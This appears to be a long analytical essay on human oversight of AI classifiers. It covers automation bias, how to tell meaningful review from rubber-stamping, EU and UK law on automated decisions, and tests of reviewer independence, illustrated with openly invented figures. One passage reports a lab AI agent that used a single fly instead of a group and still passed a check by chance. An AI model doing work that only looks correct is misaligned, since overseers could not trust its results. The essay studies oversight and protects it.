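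However, the three departments also differed in their workload, their images and their opinion of the tools, so we can't be sure which difference mattered most. We also don't know whether the breast specialists were wrong to ignore their tool, because the researchers had no long-term results for the patients. Having something to check can also mislead people. In Chanda and colleagues' later experiment, some physicians gave up correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI.

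### Colleagues and thermometers

A defender of Klein's theory can reply that people often make sense of things they can't inspect. Few people who trust a thermometer could explain how it works. Joe found out that he was off course without opening his gyroscope. As Lebovitz and colleagues point out, human experts can't fully explain their reasoning to each other either, yet they still work together. On this view, a user who watches how the classifier behaves across enough varied cases doesn't need to know what goes on inside it.

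This reply is right about a good many classifiers. In the daylight example, the user's mistake was to check only photos from the recipe site. Suppose 5 per cent of the photos in real use show healthy food at night. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

and on average it would contain three. She wouldn't need to suspect the light beforehand, because she would see the classifier reject a perfectly good salad and start to wonder why. For a combination that occurs once in a thousand photos, though, she would need about 3,000 photos for the same chance. Watching works well for common failures and badly for rare ones.

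The user also has to recognise an error. We can check a thermometer in melting ice because we know it should read 0°C. She knows that a plain green salad is healthy at any hour, so a wrong label on it will stand out. But if the classifier rejects a creamy salad because of the light, she may assume the cream was the reason, agree, and add it to her definition. Hidden cues are therefore most dangerous in borderline cases, where she has no firm answer to compare with the label.

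Users also need time to learn from a classifier's behaviour, and the classifier has to stay the same in the meantime. The hospital's tools couldn't change in use, because US regulators had to approve each new version. When a user negotiates over a category, the classifier may change every few minutes, and some of what she learned about the last version may no longer hold.

The comparison with colleagues is weaker than the one with instruments. A new colleague who agreed with the dietitian about 40 photos would probably agree about the next 40, because people learn what food is in roughly similar ways. If he made an odd judgement, she could ask him about it and argue. A classifier can agree with her just as often for a reason neither of them would consider, such as whether the photo was taken after dark, so its agreement on the same 40 photos should reassure her much less.

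## How can meaningful judgement be told apart from ratification?

If a law applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone, a company can avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". Several laws therefore specify what that person must be able to do.

### What the law requires, and since when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applicants. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice odd behaviour, interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before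 anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. In the Council of the EU's legal text, lawmakers mention delays in preparing the technical standards that providers would use to comply.

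Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for reducing automation bias between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. A more basic problem is that awareness may not help much. Noticing the AI's mistakes didn't stop Vicente and Matute's participants from copying them.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can't avoid this restriction by having an employee routinely apply the automated result without influencing it. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

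The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a penalty for breaking this rule. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch regulator found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber has appealed. Because the regulator ruled that these decisions were fully automated, the case doesn't settle how much a human reviewer would have had to do.

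Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This part of the Act has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. It doesn't define "meaningful", but a minister can make regulations about which cases count. The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions don't count as "entirely automated" if a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, and even someone who approved everything without looking would have that opportunity.

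The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, sets out criteria for human review in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. These criteria apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code that courts will have to take into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

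### Does rewriting a definition count as involvement?

A filter for food photos is too trivial for any of these laws to cover. But a moderator could use the same method to write the definition of fraud used to suspend drivers, and then it would matter whether her work on the definition counted as meaningful judgement.

Under the ICO's draft, designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions, because the design comes long before anyone decides about a particular person. The draft treats simple rules differently, so when software applies a business's choice of which payment cards to accept, the business has made the decision. But the system makes the decision when a lettings platform uses it to analyse someone's payment history and behaviour and decide whether they can rent a house.

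A category definition can settle cases itself or leave them to the model's judgement. "Exclude drinks with more than ten grams of sugar" settles them, much like the rule about payment cards. "Exclude heavy creamy dressing" leaves the model to decide what counts as heavy, and almost any definition worth giving to a language model leaves it a similar decision. On this reading, the moderator could spend a week on a thoughtful definition of fraud and still have no meaningful involvement in the suspension of any driver. That seems harsh, but it fits the evidence that models often apply a definition differently from how its writer meant it.

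### What the standards leave unmeasured

Most of the employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* thought that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because a manager picked the candidates. In one case study, a tool scored candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and treats the red rejections as solely automated, though a green candidate in the same process might get a proper human decision.

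That manager is easy to fault because they barely looked. Suppose another manager reads every red candidate's answers, knows how the tool works, has full authority to overrule it, and still rejects them all. This manager appears to meet all five criteria. But the red score might have influenced how the manager read the answers, and the same answers marked green might have seemed promising. Whether the approval was ratification depends on what the manager would have done with a different score, and none of the criteria covers that.

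Langer and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They suggest counting how many wrong outputs overseers detect and override, and comparing the system's performance with and without oversight. They also plan a software toolkit to make oversight testable. But the participants who discussed the law concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight needs a normative judgement, so measurement alone cannot set one. The proposed measures also work best when somebody knows the right answer. A low number of overrides could mean that the overseer is passive or that the system is good, and with creamy salads there may be no fact by which to decide.

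### Two ways to reach 95 per cent agreement

Suppose Anna and Ben each spend an afternoon revising a "healthy food" classifier. Before they start, each labels 200 photos without seeing the model's labels, and the classifier labels the same photos from a two-word description. Each disagrees with it on 60 photos. Afterwards each labels the photos again, still unaided, and the classifier applies that person's finished definition. Each now disagrees with it on only 10 photos, so agreement has risen from 70 to 95 per cent for both.

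To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that nothing changed on the 140 photos they agreed about from the beginning.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Photos in dispute at the start | 60 | 60 |
| Settled because the person switched | 35 | 15 |
| Settled because the classifier switched | 15 | 35 |
| Still in dispute | 10 | 10 |
| Final agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Person's share of movement | 70% | 30% |

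The last row comes from a simple ratio:

person's share of movement = disputes settled by the person switching / all disputes settled

This share is 35/50 for Anna and 15/50 for Ben. Anna mostly changed her labels to match the classifier's, while Ben mostly changed the classifier to match his. A test that used only their final labels couldn't distinguish the two sessions. Calculating the share requires labels from before the session, which the study of Agile Deliberation didn't collect.

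### How many switches would have happened anyway?

Anna might have changed some of her labels even without a classifier. Some of those changes would correct slips, which are more likely among the disputed photos than among the rest because a careless label can create a disagreement with a reasonably accurate classifier.

A control group can show how much this matters. Suppose similar people label the same photos, spend the afternoon without the model, and label them again. On average, their first labels also disagree with the classifier's on 60 photos, and they change 12 of those labels. That is 20 per cent, close to the rate at which Kulesza and colleagues' experts changed their labels. Because there are only two possible labels, each of those 12 changes matches the classifier's original answer, even though these people never saw it.

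We can take those 12 switches out of both halves of the ratio:

adjusted share = (switches by the person − 12) / (disputes settled − 12)

Anna's share falls from 70 to 61 per cent (23/38), and Ben's from 30 to 8 per cent (3/38). Ben switched hardly more often than he would have alone, but about two-thirds of Anna's switches still need another explanation.

Subtracting the control group's average gives only a rough estimate of the model's influence. If the classifier had also switched on one of those 12 photos, the dispute would have stayed unresolved. Twelve is also an average, and if people in the control group ranged from 2 to 22, Ben's three extra switches would not show that the model influenced him. The control group should look at the same borderline photos as Anna and Ben, but without labels or explanations. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the model's influence from the effect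 of spending an afternoon thinking about the salad category.

It also helps to check whether the switches share a reason. If Anna decided once that fruit juice is too sugary, that decision could account for 15 of her 35 switches, and she would have changed her mind far fewer than 35 times.

### Why moving towards the model isn't proof of ratification

Anna may have moved because she learned something, as people did from the accurate algorithm in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. Perhaps she had never thought about the sugar in juice until she read about it in an explanation. We would expect a high share of movement from someone who learns well as well as from someone who gives in easily.

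Ben's low share doesn't rule out ratification either. He might have firm views about fried food and sweets, which would explain the 35 photos on which his view prevailed over the classifier's, but none about creamy salads, where he accepted whatever the classifier suggested. Or he might hardly have read the explanations, like the breast specialists who dismissed their tool's marks at a glance.

The share of movement measures how people responded to the outputs they got, but ratification depends on how they would have responded to other plausible outputs. A tester therefore has to change the outputs and see how people respond.

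### Planted errors

A tester can mix wrong labels in with the real ones. For example, she could take 20 photos that Anna labelled without hesitation before the session and show them with the opposite label and a fluent explanation, among 180 photos whose labels Anna should accept.

If Anna rejects 17 of the 20 planted errors and 9 of the other 180 labels, she can tell errors from correct labels. If she rejects only 4 of the 20, that suggests she is approving what she sees. We also need to count her rejections among the other 180, because someone who rejected half of all the labels at random would catch about 10 of the planted errors but also reject about 90 good labels.

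The same method would work in the recruitment case. An employer could add a few strong invented applications and give them red scores. A manager who only glances at the red-scored applications will reject them, and those rejections are much better evidence of how carefully the manager reads than the manager's own account.

But planted errors can be too easy to catch. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most misspelt figures but missed most of those that broke the written rules. A doughnut labelled "healthy" tests little more than whether Anna is paying attention. People who know about the planted errors may also look harder than usual.

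A failed test can also be misleading, because Anna may accept the label "unhealthy" on a glass of juice after changing her mind about juice since the morning. The tester can check this by asking her afterwards to label the planted photos again without seeing the model's answers, though the model may have influenced these labels too.

The main limitation of planting errors is that the planted labels must be clearly wrong, so the test only works where Anna has a firm standard. Ratification is most likely where she has none. Passing the test shows that she can detect mistakes, which meaningful judgement requires, but it doesn't show whether she has her own reasons for the borderline labels.

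### Making the model argue for the opposite label

For borderline cases, a tester can have the model argue for a label chosen at random. With 40 borderline photos, for example, the model explains why the food is healthy for 20 and why it isn't for the other 20, regardless of its own answer. Here are some invented results.

| | Accepted as healthy when the model argued for it | Accepted as healthy when the model argued against it | Difference |
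|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 15 points |
| Ben | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 70 points |

With so few photos, Anna's 15 points could easily be chance, but Ben's 70 points could not. Ben looked more independent than Anna when we counted who had moved, but he approves nearly anything the model suggests on borderline photos. Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to measuring ratification itself.

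The tester can do the same with definitions. Half the users could receive a draft line that excludes creamy salads, and the other half an equally well-written line that allows them. If nearly everyone approves the line they get, the approvals are very little evidence of what they think. This would be easy to add to a system like Agile Deliberation, where the model already has to explain why a user might disagree with it.

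In Ben's defence, whether a creamy salad is healthy may be an open question, and a reasonable person who hears decent arguments for only one side might well accept it. The tester can check this by varying the quality of the reasons. Some explanations would mention something relevant, such as a dressing with more calories than the rest of the meal, and others something silly, such as the colour of the bowl. If Ben follows the relevant reasons and rejects the silly ones, he is open to persuasion, but if he follows both equally often, he is following the label.

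The test can also make Anna look more independent than she is. A model may argue less convincingly for a label it wouldn't have chosen, and Anna may resist those arguments only because they are weak. Independent readers should first rate how convincing the arguments are, without knowing which label the model would have chosen.

### New photos, without the model

The tester could also wait a week and ask Anna and Ben to label new photos without a model. Anna and Ben would first write down their standard, so that someone else could apply it to the same photos and see whether it predicts their labels.

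If Ben goes back to labelling creamy salads as he did before the session, even though he approved a definition that treats them differently, that suggests he never really accepted the definition. If Anna's labels fit her finished definition, and she can extend it to a dish that never came up, such as noodles in coconut milk, that is some evidence that she now holds the standard herself.

A pass here shows that Anna's standard lasted, but not that she reached it by thinking about it. She could have absorbed a bias from the model that persists without it, as Vicente and Matute's participants did, and apply it very consistently. Her stated reasons wouldn't settle how she reached the standard, because people are good at finding a rule in hindsight, as Weick describes. The tester therefore also needs the opposite-label test, preferably early in the session, to see how readily Anna would have adopted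 a different standard.

Going back to an old standard is ambiguous too. Ben may have forgotten the new definition, or he may be inconsistent, as people often are when they label without a model. The control group can again serve as a comparison if its members also return after a week to label the new photos.

### Auditing the categories as well as the labels

A person can pass all of these tests on single photos and still have accepted the model's list of sub-categories without much thought. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) proposes an eight-step audit of such lists. Researchers give several models the same material and instructions, let each write its own codebook, and compare the codebooks and the resulting labels.

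They tried it on 668 interviews from one organisation, which they divided into six themes and 13,166 short passages. For each theme, eight models each read the same 15 interviews and wrote a codebook. Each model then labelled all the passages three times with its own codebook and three times with a shared one that Claude Opus 4.8 had written.

In their codebooks, GPT-4.1 averaged 15 categories per theme and DeepSeek's model averaged 25. On workload, Claude Opus had separate categories for working hours and for protected time and recovery, while GPT-4.1 divided the subject into intensity, prioritising tasks and switching between them. An analyst using GPT-4.1's list couldn't easily count the employees who said they never had time to recover, and would see nothing in the list to prompt her to try.

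Each model's repeated runs on its own codebook agreed fairly well, averaging 0.76 to 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Different models using the shared codebook agreed less, at about 0.69. A model that gives the same answer every time can therefore seem more authoritative than it should, because another capable model would often read the same passage and definition differently.

Each model wrote only one codebook per theme, so we don't know how much of the variety comes from differences between models. The same model might have written a rather different codebook on a second attempt. In the agreement figures, two runs also count as agreeing when both leave a passage unlabelled, and the models left between a quarter and two-fifths of the passages unlabelled when using their own codebooks.

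The audit can't detect ratification by itself because no people took part in the labelling, but it produces up to eight plausible lists for the same interviews, which are good material for a test. Researchers could randomly assign each analyst one of these lists to revise. If the revised lists ended up much alike, the analysts would be contributing something of their own. If each stayed close to its original, the choice of model would have determined the categories, however many edits the analysts had made.

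Tamme and colleagues also call for independent human assessment of the categories and the labels, including the passages that the models left unlabelled. Experts who label a sample for this assessment shouldn't see the model's labels, which the researcher who checked the DOCKET benchmark did see. Experts who compare codebooks shouldn't know who wrote them, whereas the models in this audit could see which model had written the codebook they were applying.

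Blind experts may still disagree with each other, so a check needs several of them. The more they disagree, the less we can learn from a mismatch with the model. An expert comparing two finished codebooks might also carefully choose the better one without noticing that both lack the same category. People who have first built their own list from the interviews, as two of Choi and colleagues' experts had, are better able to notice such a gap.

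## Which working arrangements protect independent judgement?

A reviewer can write down her own labels before she sees the model's, as two of Choi and colleagues' experts did when they made their own list of topics before seeing GPT-4's. She can then compare the model's labels with her own, and if she changes her mind, there is a record of it.

### Judging first and looking afterwards

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's rating. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and saw an invented AI's rating of each defendant's guilt. The rating fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants had to confirm or change the AI's rating before giving their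 own judgement, and the other half judged first. Across this and a second experiment, wrong ratings made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the rating first.

The researchers took the AI-first order from RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment, then press one of two buttons to confirm or modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time. Only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend, but that figure leaves out all other ratings, so it doesn't show that officials should have rejected most of what they confirmed. Because officials never have to state their own view, nobody can tell how many of them had one.

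Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that is closer to the healthy food filter. People had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who had given their own answer before seeing the AI's did better and followed it less often than those who saw its answer first, though it still influenced them somewhat.

When the AI is usually right, seeing its opinion first may even help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85 per cent, while those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing the AI's opinion. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors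 who had the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

Judging first therefore seems to weaken the model's influence whether the model is right or wrong. That can be a drawback in diagnosis, where the model may detect something the doctor misses. It matters less when classifying a creamy salad, because the model has no information the user lacks about where this user ought to draw the line.

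The second opinion also has to be independent of the first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it used them in its analysis. A reviewer could easily mistake the resulting agreement for support from a second source. To prevent this, the system should get the model's label before showing the model hers.

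Asking people to answer both before and after they see AI advice also shows how much the advice changed their answers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants make a prediction about someone from a profile and rate their confidence, then see advice from one or several AIs and answer again.

*WhoSaidIt*, the project on what texts reveal about their speakers, follows the same order. Annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo see a model's outputs only after making their own first judgement. A senior expert then reviews some of the disagreements and keeps the annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it. The researchers chose this order because of findings by Choi, Schroeder and their colleagues. They had no comparison group that saw the model's labels first, so they assumed the benefit rather than measuring it.

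GPT-4o had also helped to write the guidelines that the annotators followed. For each language, the team discussed up to 100 examples with the model, and experts merged the resulting observations into one document. Under the revised guidelines, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as a sign of a vegetarian speaker. That change seems sensible, but annotators who follow such guidelines may still adopt the model's definition of the category, even if they label independently of its output.

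Judging before seeing the model's answer also protects people less over time, because their first answers can drift towards the model's, as they did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. A user could label a whole batch before seeing any of the model's answers, but those answers could still affect how she labels the next batch.

### Hiding the source, or showing two answers

Some annotation projects give the reviewer two answers and don't tell her which is the model's. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026), an expert and an open model sorted 1,615 claims from a white supremacist forum by whether they needed fact-checking. When the two disagreed, a second expert saw both labels in random order, without their sources, and could reject both. Of the 754 disputed claims, 589 ended with the first expert's label and 138 with the model's.

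The first expert may have been right more often, so this result doesn't prove that hiding the source limited the model's influence. There was also no comparison with a judge who saw the labels' sources. The final labels agreed well with those of an all-human panel, at 0.80 after correcting for chance, but the panel reused the first expert's labels, which guaranteed some of this agreement. Again, the researchers assumed that the arrangement reduces anchoring but didn't test it.

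Hiding the source of an answer might have helped Glickman and Sharot's participants, who deferred more often to answers labelled as an AI's. It would have made little difference in the New York experiment, where people responded to the suggestion itself.

Reviewers often can't tell whether a person or an AI prepared the material they are reviewing, at least with medical images. *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* describes senior radiologists who made diagnoses from material that either a junior colleague or an AI had selected. When asked which of the two had selected it, they were right in 27 per cent of cases, wrong in 25 per cent and unsure in the rest. A language model's written reasons might be easier to recognise, so a blind reviewer should probably see only the labels.

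*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) uses two models to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. When the models agree on a field, such as an address, the system accepts their transcription. When they disagree, a person sees both versions next to the original page. Yi argues that this reduces anchoring because there is no single suggestion to accept, but didn't test this.

Across the full set of 13,595 fields, each pair of models agreed more than 85 per cent of the time. People checked 60 of the accepted fields and found no errors, though a sample that small could miss an error rate of 4 per cent. Two errors remained on a test page that went through two pairs of models and a final reviewer. In each case, the two models in a pair had misread an unclear mark in the same way.

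Shared mistakes like these are a bigger problem for contested categories. Two models trained on much the same web pages may both call a creamy salad healthy. If the user reviews only the items on which the models disagree, they won't see the salad and can't object to the label. The user would also need to label some of the items on which the models agree, preferably before seeing the models' labels.

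### Warning people about errors

A simpler measure, which takes almost no effort, is to warn people that the model makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using the task from their work on inherited bias. Participants sorted pictures of tissue with help from an AI that was always wrong about one kind of picture, then sorted more pictures without it.

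The first experiment had 175 students. Some were told that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80 per cent were correct, and some were told neither. The next two experiments recruited 198 and 243 people online, and the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The last experiment also included people who read the warning but had no help from the AI.

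| Experiment and group | Errors on misleading pictures, with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| First: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Second: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

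Students who were told about the 20 per cent made roughly half as many errors as students who were told nothing, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the phase with the AI. The general warning worked about as well in the second experiment. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was on, and both groups with the AI made many more errors than people working alone.

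The third experiment gives only weak evidence that the warning still protected people after the AI was gone. Vicente and Matute conclude that it did, because the unwarned group then made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while the warned group didn't. But this doesn't show that the warned group did better than the unwarned one. The nine-point difference between those two groups may be real, but it wasn't significant.

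Warnings helped less with pictures that had equal numbers of dark and light cells, which resemble borderline cases. In the first two experiments, warnings made no significant difference to how often people classified these pictures in the direction of the AI's error. A warning may make people look harder for mistakes, but this helps only if they can recognise a mistake when they see it.

Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model after reading a warning about bias.

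### Several hypotheses in place of one recommendation

In *Explainable AI is dead, long live explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes removing the recommendation. His alternative, "evaluative AI", helps people consider several hypotheses and shows them evidence for and against each one, but leaves the choice to them.

Zheng and colleagues, including Miller, explain that the idea draws on Klein's data-frame theory, treating hypotheses as frames and evidence as data. A system that recommends one answer and explains it gives the user a single frame and data that fit it. If she has a different frame, she has to work out the conflict alone and may give up her own view.

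For the salad, an evaluative system might list the vegetables and fibre as evidence for "healthy" and the fat in the dressing as evidence against it, without recommending an answer. The user would compare the two frames herself, one of which might not have occurred to her otherwise.

But the model would still determine which hypotheses and evidence were listed, so she could adopt its list as readily as Choi's experts adopted GPT-4's topics. She would also see the model's reasons before thinking of any herself, and Kaur and colleagues claim that early explanations harm sensemaking. Letting her write down a hypothesis before seeing the list would reduce both problems. It would take longer, though, and she would have more to read for each photo than a label and one explanation.

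*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned people in the UK to five groups and analysed results from 290 of them. Everyone judged whether a theme was present in a text and marked the words that supported it. One group worked without AI. Three groups got a yes-or-no recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore alternative interpretations. The last group explored the evidence and its uncertainty without any recommendation.

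The researchers measured two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity, d′, is how well a person can tell texts with the theme from texts without it. The criterion, c, is how much evidence she needs before she says yes:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of texts with the theme in which she finds it, and F is the share of texts without the theme in which she wrongly finds it. Z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve.

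Suppose one reviewer has an H of 84 per cent and an F of 16 per cent, while another has an H of 93 per cent and an F of 31 per cent. Both have a sensitivity of about 2. If half the texts contain the theme, their accuracy is also similar, at 84 and 81 per cent. But the first reviewer's criterion is 0 and the second's is −0.5, so the second is much readier to say that a text contains the theme.

If a model's advice had made the first reviewer judge like the second, a trial that reported only accuracy might miss it. The criterion determines how creamy a salad has to be before a user rejects it, which is very close to what she and a classifier negotiate over. A change in the criterion can therefore reveal influence that F1 scores hide. However, participants in this trial practised with feedback on their answers, so the task had right answers. Even if evaluative AI clearly succeeded there, that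 wouldn't show that it protects people when no answer is right.

### Time, authority and colleagues

A moderator who has three seconds for each photo doesn't have time to judge it before seeing the software's answer, or to weigh two hypotheses, however good the software is. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that oversight can't depend on the individual user. Companies give users pause buttons and approval prompts, but a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the system has done. To intervene well, users need to understand the system, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Without these, they become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures that others caused.

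Passi and Singh want the companies that build AI to make its work easier to inspect. They want the organisations that use it to decide in advance who can stop it, demand a rerun or contest a result, and to make this part of someone's job, with time and training. Teams would also need ways to review each other's work and pass on concerns, and their organisations would need audits and the right to see the supplier's records after a failure.

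Their report is about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks, so not all of it applies to classifiers, but one case does. In a biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly instead of the group, and by chance the result was close enough to pass. The scientists noticed the error only when they went back over the steps. A "healthy food" classifier that recognises daylight can also get its labels right by luck. The scientists had the time and expertise to investigate, but a moderator with a daily quota might not. She would also need the authority to hold back a classifier whose scores look fine.

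Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked overseers what they need. In four workshops, 12 computer scientists and psychologists with marking experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking everything, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They wanted a clearer role, more insight into how the AI reached its marks, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other overseers.

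One participant looked for students who might fail because the AI had been too strict, and found the work more satisfying than the others in the group did. Several designs from the workshops would suit a classifier. One group's design separated finding errors from fixing them. This might help, because Beck and colleagues' participants let more errors through when they also had to supply the correct figure. Another removed the "accept" button for each answer, so people wouldn't feel they had to mark every one.

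The designs overseers want may not always protect their judgement. Some participants wanted a human-like AI to talk to, and one group drew a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that human-like designs could increase bias. They also didn't test whether any of the designs improve oversight, so the workshops are weaker evidence about accuracy than about what makes the work bearable.

Colleagues can offer a user with no settled view a different standard and reasons for it. But they need to form their views separately, unlike the New York annotators who had all seen the same suggestions. People who define a contested category together could each write a definition and label the same borderline photos before seeing the model's draft or each other's work. This would also make it harder for a junior moderator to repeat the manager's view.

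People may still disagree about a category after discussing it. Guan and Rieh (2026), in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, propose a shared workspace where AI agents keep competing interpretations separate, each with its evidence and the name of whoever suggested it. People then decide whether to combine them, revise them or leave the question open. Guan and Rieh present no data, but the idea suits a category like healthy food. A dietitian who excludes creamy salads and a parent who allows them might need two filters, or a vote with the objection recorded. If a model merged their views into one definition, later users might never learn that the two had disagreed.

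### Do these measures cancel out the savings?

Companies use classifiers to save time, and most of these measures take time. At Duolingo, a labelling job that used to take people two weeks now takes a model about three hours using the *WhoSaidIt* guidelines. That saving would disappear if people had to label everything first. The overseers who marked every answer again had the same problem. Passi and Singh acknowledge that agents also lose much of their value if somebody has to review everything they do.

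People mainly need independence when they set and test the standard, which takes much less work than applying it. Suppose a filter has to sort 100,000 photos, and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 556 hours. Three people could each label 200 photos without the model in a combined 3 hours and 20 minutes, then spend two full working days arguing over the definition, and still use less than a tenth of that time.

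Blind review of disputes can also save work. Ocampo and colleagues needed 2,369 human labels for 1,615 claims, counting those from the first expert and the judge. The all-human panel needed 4,918, so their method used about half as many labels, even though nearly half the claims went to a judge.

This reply works better for a food filter than for decisions with serious effects on people. A sample can show whether a definition works in general, but it doesn't help the driver whom a fraud classifier wrongly suspends. To satisfy the ICO's draft guidance, someone would have to consider each suspension properly, which would cost the company part of the saving.
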